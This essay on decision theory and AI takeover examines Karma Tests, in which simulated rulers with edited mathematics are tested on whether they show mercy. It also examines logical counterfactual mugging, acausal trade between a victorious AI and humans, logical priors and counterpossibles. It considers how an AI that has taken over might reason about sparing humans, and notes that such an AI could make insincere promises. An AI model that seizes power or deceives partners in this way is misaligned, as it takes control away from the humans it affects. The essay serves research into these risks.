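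But a more believable tester doesn't solve the problem, because someone could promise the same reward for harshness. If *q* exceeds *q*′ by 10⁻³⁰, mercy is worth more than everything the ruler owns, and the same is true of harshness if *q*′ is larger by that amount. No ruler could judge such strange possibilities finely enough to know which is the case, so increasing the reward raises the stakes without making the choice clearer. Lee rejects this style of reasoning in a discussion of whether eating honey harms bees, where he said that he wouldn't "give in to Pascal's muggings" by letting a very implausible possibility with extreme stakes outweigh everything else.

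A bounded utility function would prevent the mugging, because it limits how good any outcome can be and therefore how much a promise can be worth. Lee's example is an AI that tries to maximize the average density of paperclips across the multiverse, which can't exceed the density of solid paperclips. He thought most updateless agents with bounded goals would do better by being kind.

To see what a ceiling does to the decision, suppose the ruler's utility is

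*u*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*),

where *x* is what it owns, measured in worlds like its present one. It now has a utility of 1/2 and can never reach 1. Giving up a billionth of its world costs it about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the largest reward imaginable adds less than 1/2. It will therefore refuse unless *q* exceeds *q*′ by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, no matter what anyone promises. A reward of a tenth of a world adds about 0.024, so the gap for this reward must be about 10⁻⁸, almost the same as before. The ceiling removes the googolplex from the argument and leaves the modest offer nearly unchanged. The modest offer also seems the better one to defend, because it depends on a probability that somebody could at least argue about.

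### Would anyone run the tests?

A commenter on Lee's post objected that human plans are weak evidence about how common such tests are, especially if humans adopt the plans only to fool an AI. Lee agreed that the evidence was weak, but he thought it left a very remote possibility that the AI couldn't rule out, and that this was enough to secure a billionth of the universe. A strategic motive isn't a serious problem in itself, since others who fear defeat would share it.

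The harder problem is that humans are evidence about beings in their own world, while the testers would live outside it. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* considers a similar worry about the claim that we may be living in a simulation. That claim depends on estimates of what an advanced civilisation could compute, which we base on observations of the world around us. If our world is simulated, we may be learning only about the simulation. Lee's ruler is in a worse position, because the testers may also have edited the mathematics it uses to interpret what it sees. Human discussion of Karma Tests may bring the idea to an AI's attention without making testers much more probable.

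Lee sounded more confident in his original post, where he suggested that the vast majority of agents who think they are about to decide the fate of the universe may be in a Karma Test. This would follow if each real ruler ran many tests, since simulated rulers would then outnumber real ones. But it assumes that rulers run tests, which is the point in question. His reply to the commenter, which treats a test as only a remote possibility, is easier to believe.

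The commenter also said that a powerful civilisation that had learned to control its AIs would have no reason to run tests. Lee answered that we know very little about any outer universe, and that AI may not be the only danger there. In any conflict, a side that fears losing completely has a reason to reward mercy in simulated beings, because doing so might persuade its enemy that the enemy could be in a test too.

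The weaker side may not have the resources to simulate whole worlds while it is still afraid, and by the time it does, it may have little left to fear and so little reason to run the tests. Lee's remark that the testers might be in a test themselves suggests a possible motive even then, since they could hope that whoever is testing them will reward generosity. But those outer testers would need a motive too, and so on. The regress has to end in testers who simply like to see mercy rewarded, or who are keeping a promise made when they were still in danger.

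The proposal might be able to use simulations that others run for their own reasons. *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* argues that a simulation of our period, run for any purpose, would contain information useful to acausal traders, including who ends up with power, what they value and whether they want to trade. Someone who ran it for entertainment could sell this information. If so, a civilisation could have a reason to run the simulation even if it did not fear defeat, but a buyer would still have to want to reward mercy.

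The commenter still objected that we will probably never understand an AI's internals well enough to deceive every part of a superintelligence. Lee replied that the test subjects can be much less capable than that, and could even be no cleverer than humans, as long as they believe that nobody in their world is cleverer. The tests can also wait until humans have a friendly superintelligence to run them. If a subject notices a contradiction, the testers can return its mind to an earlier state and edit it to prevent the discovery, as many times as necessary.

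This seems a good answer, since catching and reversing a discovery is easier than preventing every discovery in advance. It also means that a ruler can't reassure itself by searching for contradictions and finding none. But if testers only have the resources to test simple minds, a very capable ruler has some reason to think that it isn't being tested. To believe that it might be, it would have to accept that the testers could be so much more capable that it looks simple to them.

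### The victims inside the test

Testing how a ruler treats the weak requires somebody it could mistreat. Lee wanted the testers to keep suffering to a minimum. They might skip the computations that involve suffering and guess the results afterwards, or use actors instead of victims. Mistakes in the performance wouldn't matter much because the testers could erase any thought in which the ruler noticed them.

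When Lee suggested under *Our Reality* that our world might be a Karma Test, another commenter said that anyone running it deserved to lose a lot of karma for all the suffering here. Lee repeated that some of the victims could be actors. The commenter, who was in chronic pain while writing, replied that at least some of the suffering had to be real. Lee thanked the commenter for the reminder and said he would be quite surprised if none of the suffering were real.

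He then tried to imagine testers who could cause it and still be fairly decent. In their universe, evolution continues far beyond human intelligence before anyone invents technology, and creatures as clever as humans live like mosquitoes, with trillions born and dying every day. The testers create our world and let tens of billions of people live and die in it, often unpleasantly, but this adds less suffering than nature in their own universe produces in a day. They give everyone who dies an afterlife of a billion years, and they create 10% more happy lives to offset the miserable ones, much as some people who eat meat donate money to make up for it. They expect the tests to make their own enemies kinder to weaker creatures, which they think will do more good than the tests do harm. Lee compared their attitude to ours towards animals. We will kill a sick animal to end its pain, though we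 wouldn't do the same to a person.

An offset may persuade someone who only adds up happiness and suffering, but it is less convincing to someone who thinks it wrong to create a person for a tyrant to torment. The testers would be powerful agents using weak ones to protect themselves, which is close to the behaviour a Karma Test is meant to discourage.

*Our Reality* treats the suffering in our world as some evidence that the simulator is indifferent to it, since many people would consider it immoral to create such a world. By the same reasoning, a ruler that sees great suffering should lower its estimate of *q*, because kind testers would avoid causing it. Using actors would weaken this evidence, since the ruler can't tell a good actor from a victim. Lee's reply therefore works better on the ruler than it did on the commenter, because a person in pain knows that their own pain is real.

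### Where the tester lives

Lee described a Karma Test as a way to carry out logical counterfactual mugging. *VDT*, a humorous post about decision theory, gives a short version of this puzzle. A predictor asks you for $100 because some distant digit of pi is even. If the digit had been odd, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay when the digit was even. It is unclear what the predictor should examine, since the digit couldn't have been different. A commenter on that post suggested that the predictor might edit your memory so that you remembered pi as always having started with 3.15. Lee's critic likewise thought that parts of Lee's post could become the standard account of how the predictor decides whether to pay.

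The predictor can make the question definite by editing someone's mind to give them a false belief and watching what they do. But this also turns the puzzle into an ordinary deception. In a Karma Test, the testers, the simulated ruler and the reward all exist in one consistent world, and only the ruler's beliefs are false. Even a selfish ruler that considers only the effects of its acts has a reason to be merciful, because its mercy would cause the testers to reward it.

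In pure logical trade, the ruler's mathematics is correct. The partner would hold power only in an impossible world, so nothing the ruler does can cause the partner to act. *Acausal Trade* mentions "impossible possible worlds" as a way to model probabilities. Such a model can describe an agent's uncertainty about a digit of pi, but it can't produce any paperclips for the ruler. A ruler that knew the digit would need some other reason to give anything up, such as a policy it adopted before learning the digit.

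A ruler can't tell from the inside whether testers have edited its mathematics. If it spares the weak because of Lee's argument and there are no testers, it has made a sensible bet and lost. Nobody anywhere rewards it, but the weak still benefit.

A world where 2 + 2 really equals 5 may be too incoherent for anyone to say what its inhabitants want. This is a problem for trade with such a world, but a Karma Test only needs the false mathematics to convince a mind that the testers can edit. But a working Karma Test would not show that a partner in an impossible world could keep its side of a bargain.

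### Altering only the odds of a takeover

Lee first asked whether his scheme or Matolcsi's was better, but later said this was the wrong question, because people could use both and each would make up for the other's weaknesses. When Matolcsi still doubted that an AI would guess it should be kind to weaker agents in general, Lee described a narrower version he had spent more time on. This version is closer to the 2024 scheme of rewarding an AI with planets. The testers reward the AI directly for sharing with humans, and the only part of mathematics they alter is how likely an AI is to succeed in taking over the world. The AI can then never be sure that it won, even if mathematics seems to prove that humans lose 99.9999% of the time. Lee had not yet written a post about this version, partly because he was still working out how to convince sceptics such as Soares and Wei Dai.

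The narrower version is easier for the AI to carry out because it knows who its humans are and can ask them what they want, without having to decide whether insects or rocks count as weaker agents. Strangers from unknown universes also have little reason to want humans helped or harmed, so there may be fewer testers who would reward harming humans. However, *q* now includes only testers who care about humans. Matolcsi said the idea might work, but he wasn't sure that anyone could speak of "humans" in a simulation where logic is different.

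A comment under *VDT* describes a similar plan, in which humans and the AI each run "verification simulations" of the other with the takeover result reversed. Neither side learns whether it is in such a simulation until long after both have committed to sparing the other. The comment also suggests training each AI to believe that humans may already have won and may be watching it. Early AIs would accept this because they believe what they are taught in training, and each could pass the belief on to its successor. The comment argues that further training wouldn't remove the belief, because it affects what an AI should do only once the AI can take over. That may be too optimistic, since a more capable AI could examine the inherited belief and find no grounds for it.

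This version also has a problem with the people who must provide the rewards. As in the ordinary bargain, many humans will be able to provide them only if controlling a powerful AI is mathematically easy. They could then simulate AIs that believe control is hard and that they have won, but rewarding those AIs would save almost nobody outside the simulations. The humans would be giving up resources because of a danger they now know never existed in their world or in nearly any other. They might do it out of a love of justice, or because they had promised to before anyone knew whether control was easy or hard.

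## Making the deal before the logical facts are known

Humans who learn that AI was easy to control might still reward a merciful AI, because they promised to while they were unsure. In pure logical trade, with no simulation to rely on, the AI has to keep the same kind of promise. It must give something up even after learning that its power follows from a mathematical fact, because the bargain looked good before it knew that fact. Writers on LessWrong have argued since 2009 about whether an agent should do this, mostly through a puzzle called counterfactual mugging.

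### A coin and a digit of pi

Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagined a perfectly honest predictor called Omega. Omega tosses a fair coin, it lands tails, and Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You will never meet Omega again. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

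½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the coin lands tails, paying simply costs $100. If you had known about the game beforehand, you could have signed a contract that fined you $1,000 for refusing, but Omega turns up only after the toss.

One commenter offered a more familiar case, in which your friend Bob spends $100 on a lottery ticket for you while you are out. Only two tickets are left, one of them wins $10,000, and Bob picks the losing one. Another reader thought you would still owe him the $100. A third pointed out that you have a friendship with Bob to look after, which you don't have with Omega.

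LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* lists what the main decision theories recommend. An agent using causal decision theory refuses to pay after tails because paying can't cause any gain. An agent using evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would be evidence for, also refuses. An updateless agent pays because it still gives heads the weight it had before the toss.

That agent also has to consider games it isn't playing. Another commenter invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If an agent expects to meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, paying Omega is the better policy when 4,950(1 − *p*) is greater than 10,000*p*, which means *p* is below about one in three. An updateless agent still has to account for No-mega after it meets Omega, because it evaluates its policy from a prior that includes both.

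In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaced the coin with a digit of pi. This is the logical version that Lee later linked to Karma Tests. To predict what you would have done, Omega takes the program you run, finds the step that tests the digit, swaps in the opposite answer and runs the rest. Anyone who hasn't worked out the digit will value the game at $4,950, as before. Nesov thought the two versions were essentially the same, though he admitted changing his mind more than once about whether a human should pay in either. One can dispute whether Omega's edit shows what you would have done, but suppose for now that it does.

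### A deal over one logical fact

Let L be an unknown logical fact that decides who ends up in power. If L is true, the AI wins in every possible world, and if L is false, the humans do. Everyone starts with a credence of ½ in L. The humans pledge ten stars to the AI if L is false, in return for one star if L is true.

| Who pays, and when | Expected result before anyone knows the fact | Result once the payer learns that it must pay |
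|---|---|---|
| You give Omega $100 if the coin lands tails | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| The AI gives up one star if L is true | +4.5 stars | −1 star |
| The humans give up ten stars if L is false | −4.5 stars | −10 stars |

The humans expect to lose stars even at the outset. As in the ordinary bargain, they accept this because they care more about surviving a defeat than about a few extra stars.

An AI that judges each act by what it causes will keep its star. So will an AI that is updateless about what it observes but not about what it proves. It would pay Omega when the outcome depends on a coin flip, but once it has proved L, it gives no weight to the case where L is false. Only an AI that is also updateless about logic gives up its star, because it still weights both cases at ½ after learning that one is impossible.

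### Only one of the two worlds

The ordinary bargain doesn't ask for this, because its branches all exist together and the paperclips that the AI gets in return are real.

With L, only one of the two worlds is consistent. If L is true, an AI in power gives up one star in every world, and no world contains humans who give up ten in return. If L is false, humans give up ten stars in every world, and no AI gives up one. Either way, whoever has power gives up stars in every world and receives nothing.

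Nesov's original puzzle raised some of this difficulty. He stipulated a coin that lands the same way in nearly all branches, so that the person paying couldn't take comfort in having rich counterparts in other branches. But a world where that coin landed heads is possible, and someone could coherently care about it. It is much less clear that anyone can care about a world where a true theorem is false.

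Wei Dai (2012) described the closest precedent for the deal over L in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. Omega puts a paperclip maximiser in charge of a universe because the millionth digit of pi is odd. The universe can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If the digit had been even, Omega would have put a staple maximiser in charge of a universe that could produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples. The staple maximiser asks for control. It argues that before either of them knew the digit, they would both have agreed to swap control, since a half chance of 10^20 is far better than a half chance of 10^10.

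Dai did not say who was right. He wondered how far to take the principle if the staple maximiser is right, and what deal you would have made if you hadn't known that 1 + 1 = 2. He also wondered whether, if the staple maximiser is wrong, the two should refuse to swap even while the digit is still unknown.

One commenter thought at first that knowing the digit was enough to decide. Their reason was that an agent usually learns from an observation which of many existing worlds it is in, but can learn from a calculation that the other world doesn't exist and so has no value. Dai then asked whether the commenter would accept if Omega had offered, before anyone could calculate the digit, to replace them with an agent that would later hand over control. Accepting seems right, because it gives a 50% chance of 10^20 paperclips. The commenter changed their mind, changed it back, and finally said they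 no longer knew how to think about such decisions. Dai replied that he was in a similar state.

Another reader thought the paperclip maximiser should hand over control for a reason that didn't involve impossible worlds. There are presumably many universes where similar games take place, and the roles are reversed in about half of them. These universes all exist, so their agents can benefit one another in the ordinary way.

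Whether this helps with L depends on how general L is. If each species' success in controlling its AI depends on a different mathematical fact, then some species really do win, and they could compensate the losers here. But L might be a fact about controlling any mind cleverer than its makers, in which case every species loses. This is logical risk, the risk that an unknown logical fact settles an outcome the same way in every possible world. Species can't insure each other against it, because they all win or lose together.

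### Whose uncertainty sets the price

In the ordinary bargain, the exchange rate depends on the share of branches that humans win, which is a fact about the world even if nobody knows it. With L, the share is either all or none, so the rate has to come from somebody's earlier uncertainty about L. An AI whose fixed prior gives the humans a chance of ½ will trade a star for anything over one star, so ten is more than enough. If its prior gives them 0.001, it will want more than 999 stars, and at 10^−30 it will want more than the reachable universe holds. If it was never uncertain, perhaps because it could prove L as soon as it had any goals, no deal is possible.

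*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), written after a meeting of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that an agent should inherit a "logical prior" from its creators, who lacked the computing power to settle the facts in question. This would suit the humans well. Soares objected to treating a 20% credence in winning as a share of branches, but 20% is the right figure in a deal based on the humans' own uncertainty.

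The case for inheriting a prior is that creators who are unsure of a fact will want to build an agent that keeps its side of the deal. But their preference gives an AI that has escaped their control much less reason to do so, because that AI has already turned out differently from what they wanted.

If the AI uses its own prior, the two sides may start with different ones. Let *a* be the AI's prior probability that the humans win, and *h* the humans' own. As before, *R* is the payment, *c* is the AI's cost, and *V* and *v* are the values to the humans of being spared and of one more star. The AI agrees if *aR* is greater than (1 − *a*)*c*, and the humans agree if (1 − *h*)*V* is greater than *hRv*. Some payment satisfies both when

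*V*/*v* > *c* × (1 − *a*)/*a* × *h*/(1 − *h*).

If *a* and *h* are equal, the last two terms cancel, leaving the same condition as the ordinary bargain. If the humans think the chance is ½ and the AI thinks it is 0.001, being spared has to be worth 999 times as much to the humans as in the ordinary bargain. Someone who badly wants their family to live might still agree, but fewer people would.

Disagreement can also help. If the humans give themselves a chance of 0.1 and the AI gives them ½, the right-hand side falls to a ninth of *c*. Even a total utilitarian, who gains nothing from moving a star between worlds, would then accept. The two sides would in effect be betting against each other about L, each expecting to gain.

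### When to stop learning

To have a prior over logical facts, an agent needs a sensible way to be uncertain about them. Yuan's *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016) introduced the problem by asking readers for the 10^100th digit of pi. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues had proposed a method that year called logical induction, which works like a market in mathematical statements.

A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price serves as a probability. Every day, a prover publishes more theorems. The traders are computer programs, and they include every strategy that a computer can run reasonably fast. The market sets its prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose no fast program can find a pattern in distant digits of pi. A share in "this digit is 7" should then cost about ten cents until someone can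 calculate the digit, because a trader could profit if the market kept pricing such shares too high or too low.

This gives a series of opinions that improve over time, but an updateless agent needs a single prior, so it has to pick one day's prices and keep to them. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposes using an early stage of the market to choose a policy, because its less-informed prices can still reflect correlations that a better-informed agent would no longer see.

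But the agent can stop too early. Prices in the first few days depend heavily on which traders come first, and an agent that relied on them might owe something to worlds where 1 + 1 isn't 2. If the agent waits too long, the market will have nearly settled whether L is true, and the humans won't be able to offer enough for a deal. Logical induction guarantees good probabilities in the long run, but it doesn't determine whether an agent should stop when L is at ½ or at 0.001.

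*Doubts about Updatelessness* offers a partial answer: learn everything that would be the same in both cases before choosing a policy. Its example uses two bits. The first is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second matches it 75% of the time. A predictor asks for $1 if the second bit is 0. If the second bit is 1, it gives $2 to an agent that would have paid. An agent that always agrees to pay makes 50 cents on average, while one that looks at the first bit and agrees only if it is 1 averages 62.5 cents.

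Looking helps only if the predictor holds the first bit fixed when it imagines a different second bit. An AI reasoning this way about L should therefore use any evidence that would also exist if L were false. For instance, it might consider how often human software fails. If this lowered the humans' chance from ½ to ¼, the AI would need at least three stars in return for each star it gave up, rather than one, so the offer of ten would still be enough. But the AI must know what else would change if L were false, which is hard to say for mathematical facts.

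The same post describes an agent that exploits the game by knowing the digit in advance. If the digit means that Omega will never ask for money, the agent adopts a policy of paying, which costs nothing and earns the reward. If the digit means that Omega will ask, the agent refuses. An AI could do the same with L. If it knew that L was false, it could promise to spare the humans without ever having to keep the promise. Humans who had won would have trouble telling such an AI from a sincere partner.

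Even a sincere AI has to make sure it still keeps the deal as it becomes smarter. Garrabrant (2017), in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, explained why this is harder when an agent learns logical facts than when it learns from observations. In simple models of updatelessness, the agent already knows all of mathematics and learns only by observing. It can list at the start what to do after each possible observation, and its later selves follow the list. An agent that is still learning mathematics can't write such a list, because it can't foresee what it will prove. It has to design a more powerful successor and trust that successor to act on its behalf, which Garrabrant compared to the problem people face when they try to direct a powerful AI.

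Suppose L is the fact that nobody can reliably control a mind much cleverer than their own. Then in the world where L is true, the young AI that made the deal can't reliably control the older AI that has to honor it. The young AI may have an easier task than the humans had, since passing on its own goal with one added promise could be simpler than describing human values. But the humans would still be relying on it to bind a cleverer mind in the world where that is hardest.

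### Why keep such a deal?

A comment under Dai's post gives the main argument for paying. In its example, an agent that can't calculate the millionth digit of pi has to write a program that will meet Omega later and will be able to calculate the digit. Deciding whether the program should pay when asked is like deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 on one answer and loses $100 on the other. An agent that treats the two answers as equally likely will take the bet, so it will write a program that pays. If it would refuse to pay in the program's place, it has a reason to rewrite itself now.

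An agent that does not want to rewrite itself in this way is reflectively consistent. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) concludes that reflective consistency seems to require an agent to keep a logical prior forever, and to pay even when the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. The post calls this conclusion startling and asks whether it can be avoided.

Making the deal before the logical facts are known is appealing partly because logical and ordinary ignorance can be very hard to separate. One commenter imagined a fact written inside a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Being unsure of the contents is then much the same as being unsure of the answer, and it would be odd to keep a bargain about one but not the other.

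Paying is profitable in the real world in another version of the game. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the digit turns out, and then gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid if the digit had turned out the other way. A person who always pays ends up with $9,900 for certain, and a person who always refuses gets nothing. An agent that expected many games like this would have good reason to become the kind that pays. The deal over L is different because, if L is true, nobody is left with the power to reward the AI for what it would have done if L were false.

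### Insurance sold too late

For the humans, the deal is insurance against logical risk. They give up ten stars if things go well, to have one if things go badly everywhere. An ordinary insurer can pay for a burnt house because it has collected premiums from people whose houses didn't burn. The AI receives the ten stars only if things go well, so when it owes the humans a star, it has received nothing from anyone and never will.

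In his 2017 series *Acausal Trade*, Stuart Armstrong argued that some insurance of this kind always comes too late. He agreed that an agent with time to prepare should turn itself into one that pays Omega. But if it already knows the result when it first hears about the game, it gains nothing by changing. He imagined Omega asking for money because 17 × 19 = 323. You might be unsure of the product for a moment and could use that moment to commit yourself to paying, but Armstrong thought you should obviously just check the multiplication.

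Armstrong's extreme case is a deal about the agent's own existence. Omega tells you there was an even chance that someone with quite different values would have been born instead of you, and suggests that you should therefore do something for those values. Armstrong answered that you never had a chance to profit from such a deal, because you couldn't have made it before you existed.

A victorious AI could have made the deal at a profit if, at some earlier time, it already had its present goals, had thought of the deal, and couldn't yet tell whether L was true. An AI that grew slowly might have gone through such a period. If it wanted paperclips while it was still weaker than its makers, agreeing was worth 4.5 stars to it, and on Armstrong's view it should have bound itself then. An AI whose goals formed late, or that first thought about the deal after winning, owes nothing. Humans could improve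 their chances a little by describing the deal publicly, so that an AI reads about it early.

Armstrong allowed some exceptions. Agreeing may benefit you if you might be a simulation that someone is running before the deal, which is close to Lee's idea of testing a ruler whose mathematics may be false. A large network of agents might also enforce such deals. And if every possible world exists, the agents you could have been are real, and ordinary acausal trade can reach them. This last exception doesn't help with L, because a world where L is false isn't possible.

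The simplest reason for an AI to refuse the deal is that it cares only about the real world. An AI that wants paperclips may have no reason to want them in a world that couldn't exist. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggests that a logical prior might express an agent's "logical degrees of caring", in which case an updateless agent does care about such worlds. But no argument shows that an AI must have preferences like that. Reflective consistency shows only that an AI that once gave weight to both the real world and the impossible one would have wanted to keep doing so.

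Martín Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, raised a more practical doubt. An agent that lets its actions depend on what it learns can respond better to its situation, but others may be able to exploit this. There is no universal rule for which information to act on, so each agent must rely on its prior, and a bad prior can trap it in a bad policy. Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents don't fear learning, because they react to new information the way their past selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the past self has to choose how to react before it has thought about much.

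How much this matters depends on what the prior commits the agent to. Dai's staple maximiser asks for a whole universe, and an agent that honoured many such requests would be ruined. The humans ask for one star, so an AI that made a million such deals, all of them mistakes, would lose a million stars out of perhaps 10^22. This is a reason to prefer small requests, though it won't persuade an AI that sees no reason to give up even one star.

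One of Soto's readers thought the natural policy was to update on calculations but not on observations. An agent with this policy always has reason to think clearly, and it can still cooperate in most realistic cases. It would do badly in a world full of logical muggings, but the reader couldn't see why those would be common. Soto answered that the line between calculation and observation isn't sharp, and that other agents might not respect it. The policy is still attractive, and an AI could easily end up adopting it. That AI would be open to the ordinary bargain but would turn down the deal over L.

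### Does logical trade escape the zero-sum problem?

In his exchange with Matolcsi, Lee claimed that trade across logical counterfactuals has an advantage over the ordinary bargain. The ordinary bargain doesn't increase what humans have in total, so Lee thought it was a bad deal even for a selfish person who wanted as many surviving copies of themselves as possible, because the copies in lucky branches could make more copies directly with fewer resources. He said trade over a logical fact is still zero-sum across the logical counterfactuals, but humanity gains if controlling AI turns out to be hard, and the AI gains if it turns out to be easy.

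The deal over L partly supports this. If L is true, humans gain a star in every world and give up nothing, so they hold more stars in total across everything that exists. If L is false, they lose ten stars in every world and gain nothing. Averaged over the two cases, humans lose 4.5 stars and the AI gains 4.5, so someone who values every star equally should refuse this deal too.

Lee's claim does hold for people who value each additional star less as the total grows. Suppose someone values human civilisation by the square root of the total number of stars it holds across all existing worlds. For simplicity, consider a single world of 10^22 stars. If L is false, giving up ten of these stars lowers the value by about 5 × 10^−11. If L is true, going from no stars to one raises it by 1. At even odds this is an excellent deal. The same person would refuse the ordinary bargain, because humans already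 hold many stars in the branches they win, and moving a few to the other branches only lowers the total. So logical trade can attract people who are not interested in ordinary trade, particularly those who fear that humans lose in every branch.

If L is true, the humans' star costs no human anything, but only because nobody pays the AI for it.

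## Whether a world with different logic can be specified

An AI has to know something about the people who would have won if L were false before it can expect anything from them. If L is true, those people live in a logically impossible world, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

Suppose an AI wants to know how many stars the rulers of a world where 2 + 2 = 5 would give up in exchange for mercy. Ordinary arithmetic still gives 2 + 2 = 4, so 4 = 5. Subtracting 4 from both sides gives 0 = 1, and multiplying by ten gives 0 = 10. Giving up ten stars would therefore be the same as giving up none.

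The same trick works with any contradiction. Suppose P and not-P are both true. Since P is true, "P, or the rulers hate mercy" is also true, because an "or" statement needs only one true part. But not-P rules out P, so the rulers must hate mercy. The same steps prove that they love it. "If 2 + 2 were 5, the rulers would want X" is therefore true for every X, so someone trying to please the rulers can't use it to work out what they would want.

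Assuming a wrong digit of pi leads to the same result, though after far more steps. Denying L does too if L is a theorem.

### Are all such conditionals true?

Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible supposition a counterpossible. On the standard account, which David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed, "if A were so, C would be so" is true when C holds in the possible worlds most like ours where A holds. If A holds in no possible world, there is no world where A holds and C fails, so the conditional counts as true whatever C is, just as "every unicorn in this field is white" counts as true when the field has no unicorns.

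Timothy Williamson defends this view in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*. He considers two conditionals: if whales were fish, their behaviour would differ from what it is, and if whales were fish, their behaviour would be just as it is. Whales are mammals by nature, so presumably they could not have been fish, and on the standard account both conditionals are true. Williamson explains the feeling that one must be false by how people judge conditionals. They suppose the first part and see whether they would accept the second, which normally works well but gives wrong answers when the supposition is impossible.

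Mathematical practice gives this view some support, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) noted in *On Functional Decision Theory*. To prove that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that there is one and derives consequences until two of them conflict. Mathematicians accept every step of the form "if there were a largest prime, then this would follow", including the last, which derives a contradiction.

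The opposing view is that some counterpossibles (conditionals with impossible antecedents) are true and others are false. For example, Thomas Hobbes thought he had squared the circle, which later mathematicians proved impossible with ruler and compass. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have turned into a werewolf" seems plainly false, since success in geometry doesn't do that to people. Daniel Nolan (1997), in *Impossible Worlds*, argued that philosophers should admit impossible worlds alongside possible ones and use them in the same way. The werewolf conditional is then false because Hobbes stays human in the most similar worlds where he succeeds. Berto, French and colleagues (2017), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, defended this common-sense view against Williamson's objections.

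If Williamson is right, an AI that has proved L can truly say both that the humans would have given it ten stars if L were false and that they would have given it nothing. Nolan's approach allows one answer to be better than the other, but someone has to specify which impossible worlds are most like ours. A common safeguard counts every possible world as more like ours than any impossible one, so that ordinary counterfactuals keep their usual answers. This doesn't help with L, because if L is true, every world where it is false is impossible.

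Similarity also cannot simply mean making the fewest changes. An impossible world need not respect logic, so the smallest change is to make L false and leave everything else the same. In that world the AI still wins, so the humans have no stars and nothing to trade. To be useful for trade, the ranking must favour worlds where making L false changes who holds power, while people's wishes and the exchange value of stars stay roughly the same.

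### Contradictions that take a long time to find

A more practical idea is to admit impossible worlds only if their contradictions are hard to find. The philosopher Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that a person may treat something as possible until they have worked out that it isn't. In 1975 Jaakko Hintikka defended worlds that look possible to a reasoner because their contradictions are too deep for the reasoner to find. One can make this more definite by limiting the length of proofs, so that a supposition is usable as long as nobody can derive a contradiction from it within the limit.

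Known methods would need at least about 10^40 steps to reach the digit of pi at decimal place 10^40. A machine performing 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputers, would take more than 300 trillion years. Until somebody finishes the calculation or finds a shortcut, people can suppose that the digit is even and go on doing physics, psychology and accounting as before, because none of their reasoning uses the digit. Even for a circle as large as the observable universe, about forty digits of pi are enough to calculate the circumference to within the width of an atom.

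By contrast, 2 + 2 = 5 produces a contradiction within three lines, and it can't be isolated from the rest of an AI's reasoning, because an AI uses addition to count stars, weigh losses against gains, and work out what another agent would do. Someone could accept "2 + 2 = 5" and refuse to draw any conclusions from it, but then they couldn't conclude anything about the rulers either.

Matolcsi asked what he should do to please the beings who hold power in a world where 2 + 2 = 5, and answered that he had no idea. Lee conceded that any procedure for working out what would happen if something were true can't model such a world, because it has to perform calculations such as 2 + 2 = 4 along the way. He thought that such a procedure could still handle uncertainty about statements like "P equals NP".

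We can call a logical counterfactual near if reasoners can work with it for a long time before reaching a contradiction and little of their other reasoning depends on the fact it changes. It is far if they reach a contradiction quickly and much of their other reasoning depends on that fact. Many cases lie in between.

| Supposition, if it is false | How soon a contradiction appears | What else would have to change |
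|---|---|---|
| The digit of pi at place 10^40 is even | After at least about 10^40 steps, by known methods | Hardly anything that anyone uses |
| P equals NP | Unknown, since nobody has found one | Much of cryptography, and what computers can do |
| Weaker minds can reliably control much cleverer ones (L is false) | Unknown | Who controls AI, and perhaps how other minds and institutions work |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | Within a few lines | Everything that involves counting |

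Whether a counterfactual is near also depends on who is reasoning. An AI that has proved L has already found the contradiction in supposing L false, however long the proof was. To use the supposition, it would have to go back to its prior from before the proof. A limit on proof length stops the AI from using the contradiction, but provides no information about what the winning humans would want or how much they would give in return.

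### An agent that talks itself out of five dollars

A program that chooses by proving things about its own choices can go wrong even when it isn't asked to suppose anything unusual. In the "5-and-10" problem, a program must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows the rules and its own code, and it searches for a limited time for a proof of statement S: "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." If it finds a proof, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

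This looks safe, because S seems to be false. But the program can reason about itself as follows:

1. Suppose that I will find a proof of S. Then I take the $5.
2. In that case I get $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. I don't take the $10. In classical logic "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
4. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true.

Löb's theorem states that a system able to prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can prove S. So, given enough time, the program finds a proof of S and takes the $5.

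Everything the agent proved is true. It never takes the $10, so "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true, and so is "if I take the $10, I get a million dollars". The agent's mistake is to treat such a conditional as information about what the $10 was worth.

An AI deciding whether to spare humans could make the same mistake. It might prove that sparing them would bring it nothing, using only the fact that it won't spare them. A slightly different AI that first looked for a proof in favour of sparing them might do so for an equally empty reason. Weak agents could benefit from this error, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

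One known repair is to build the agent so that if it proves it won't do something, it immediately does that thing. If its proofs are sound, it can never prove in advance what it won't do, so conditionals about its options don't become vacuously true. The repair works because the agent controls its own acts. An AI that proves L can't respond by making L false, so it has no similar way to protect its reasoning about the humans who would have won.

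### Changing one part of a diagram

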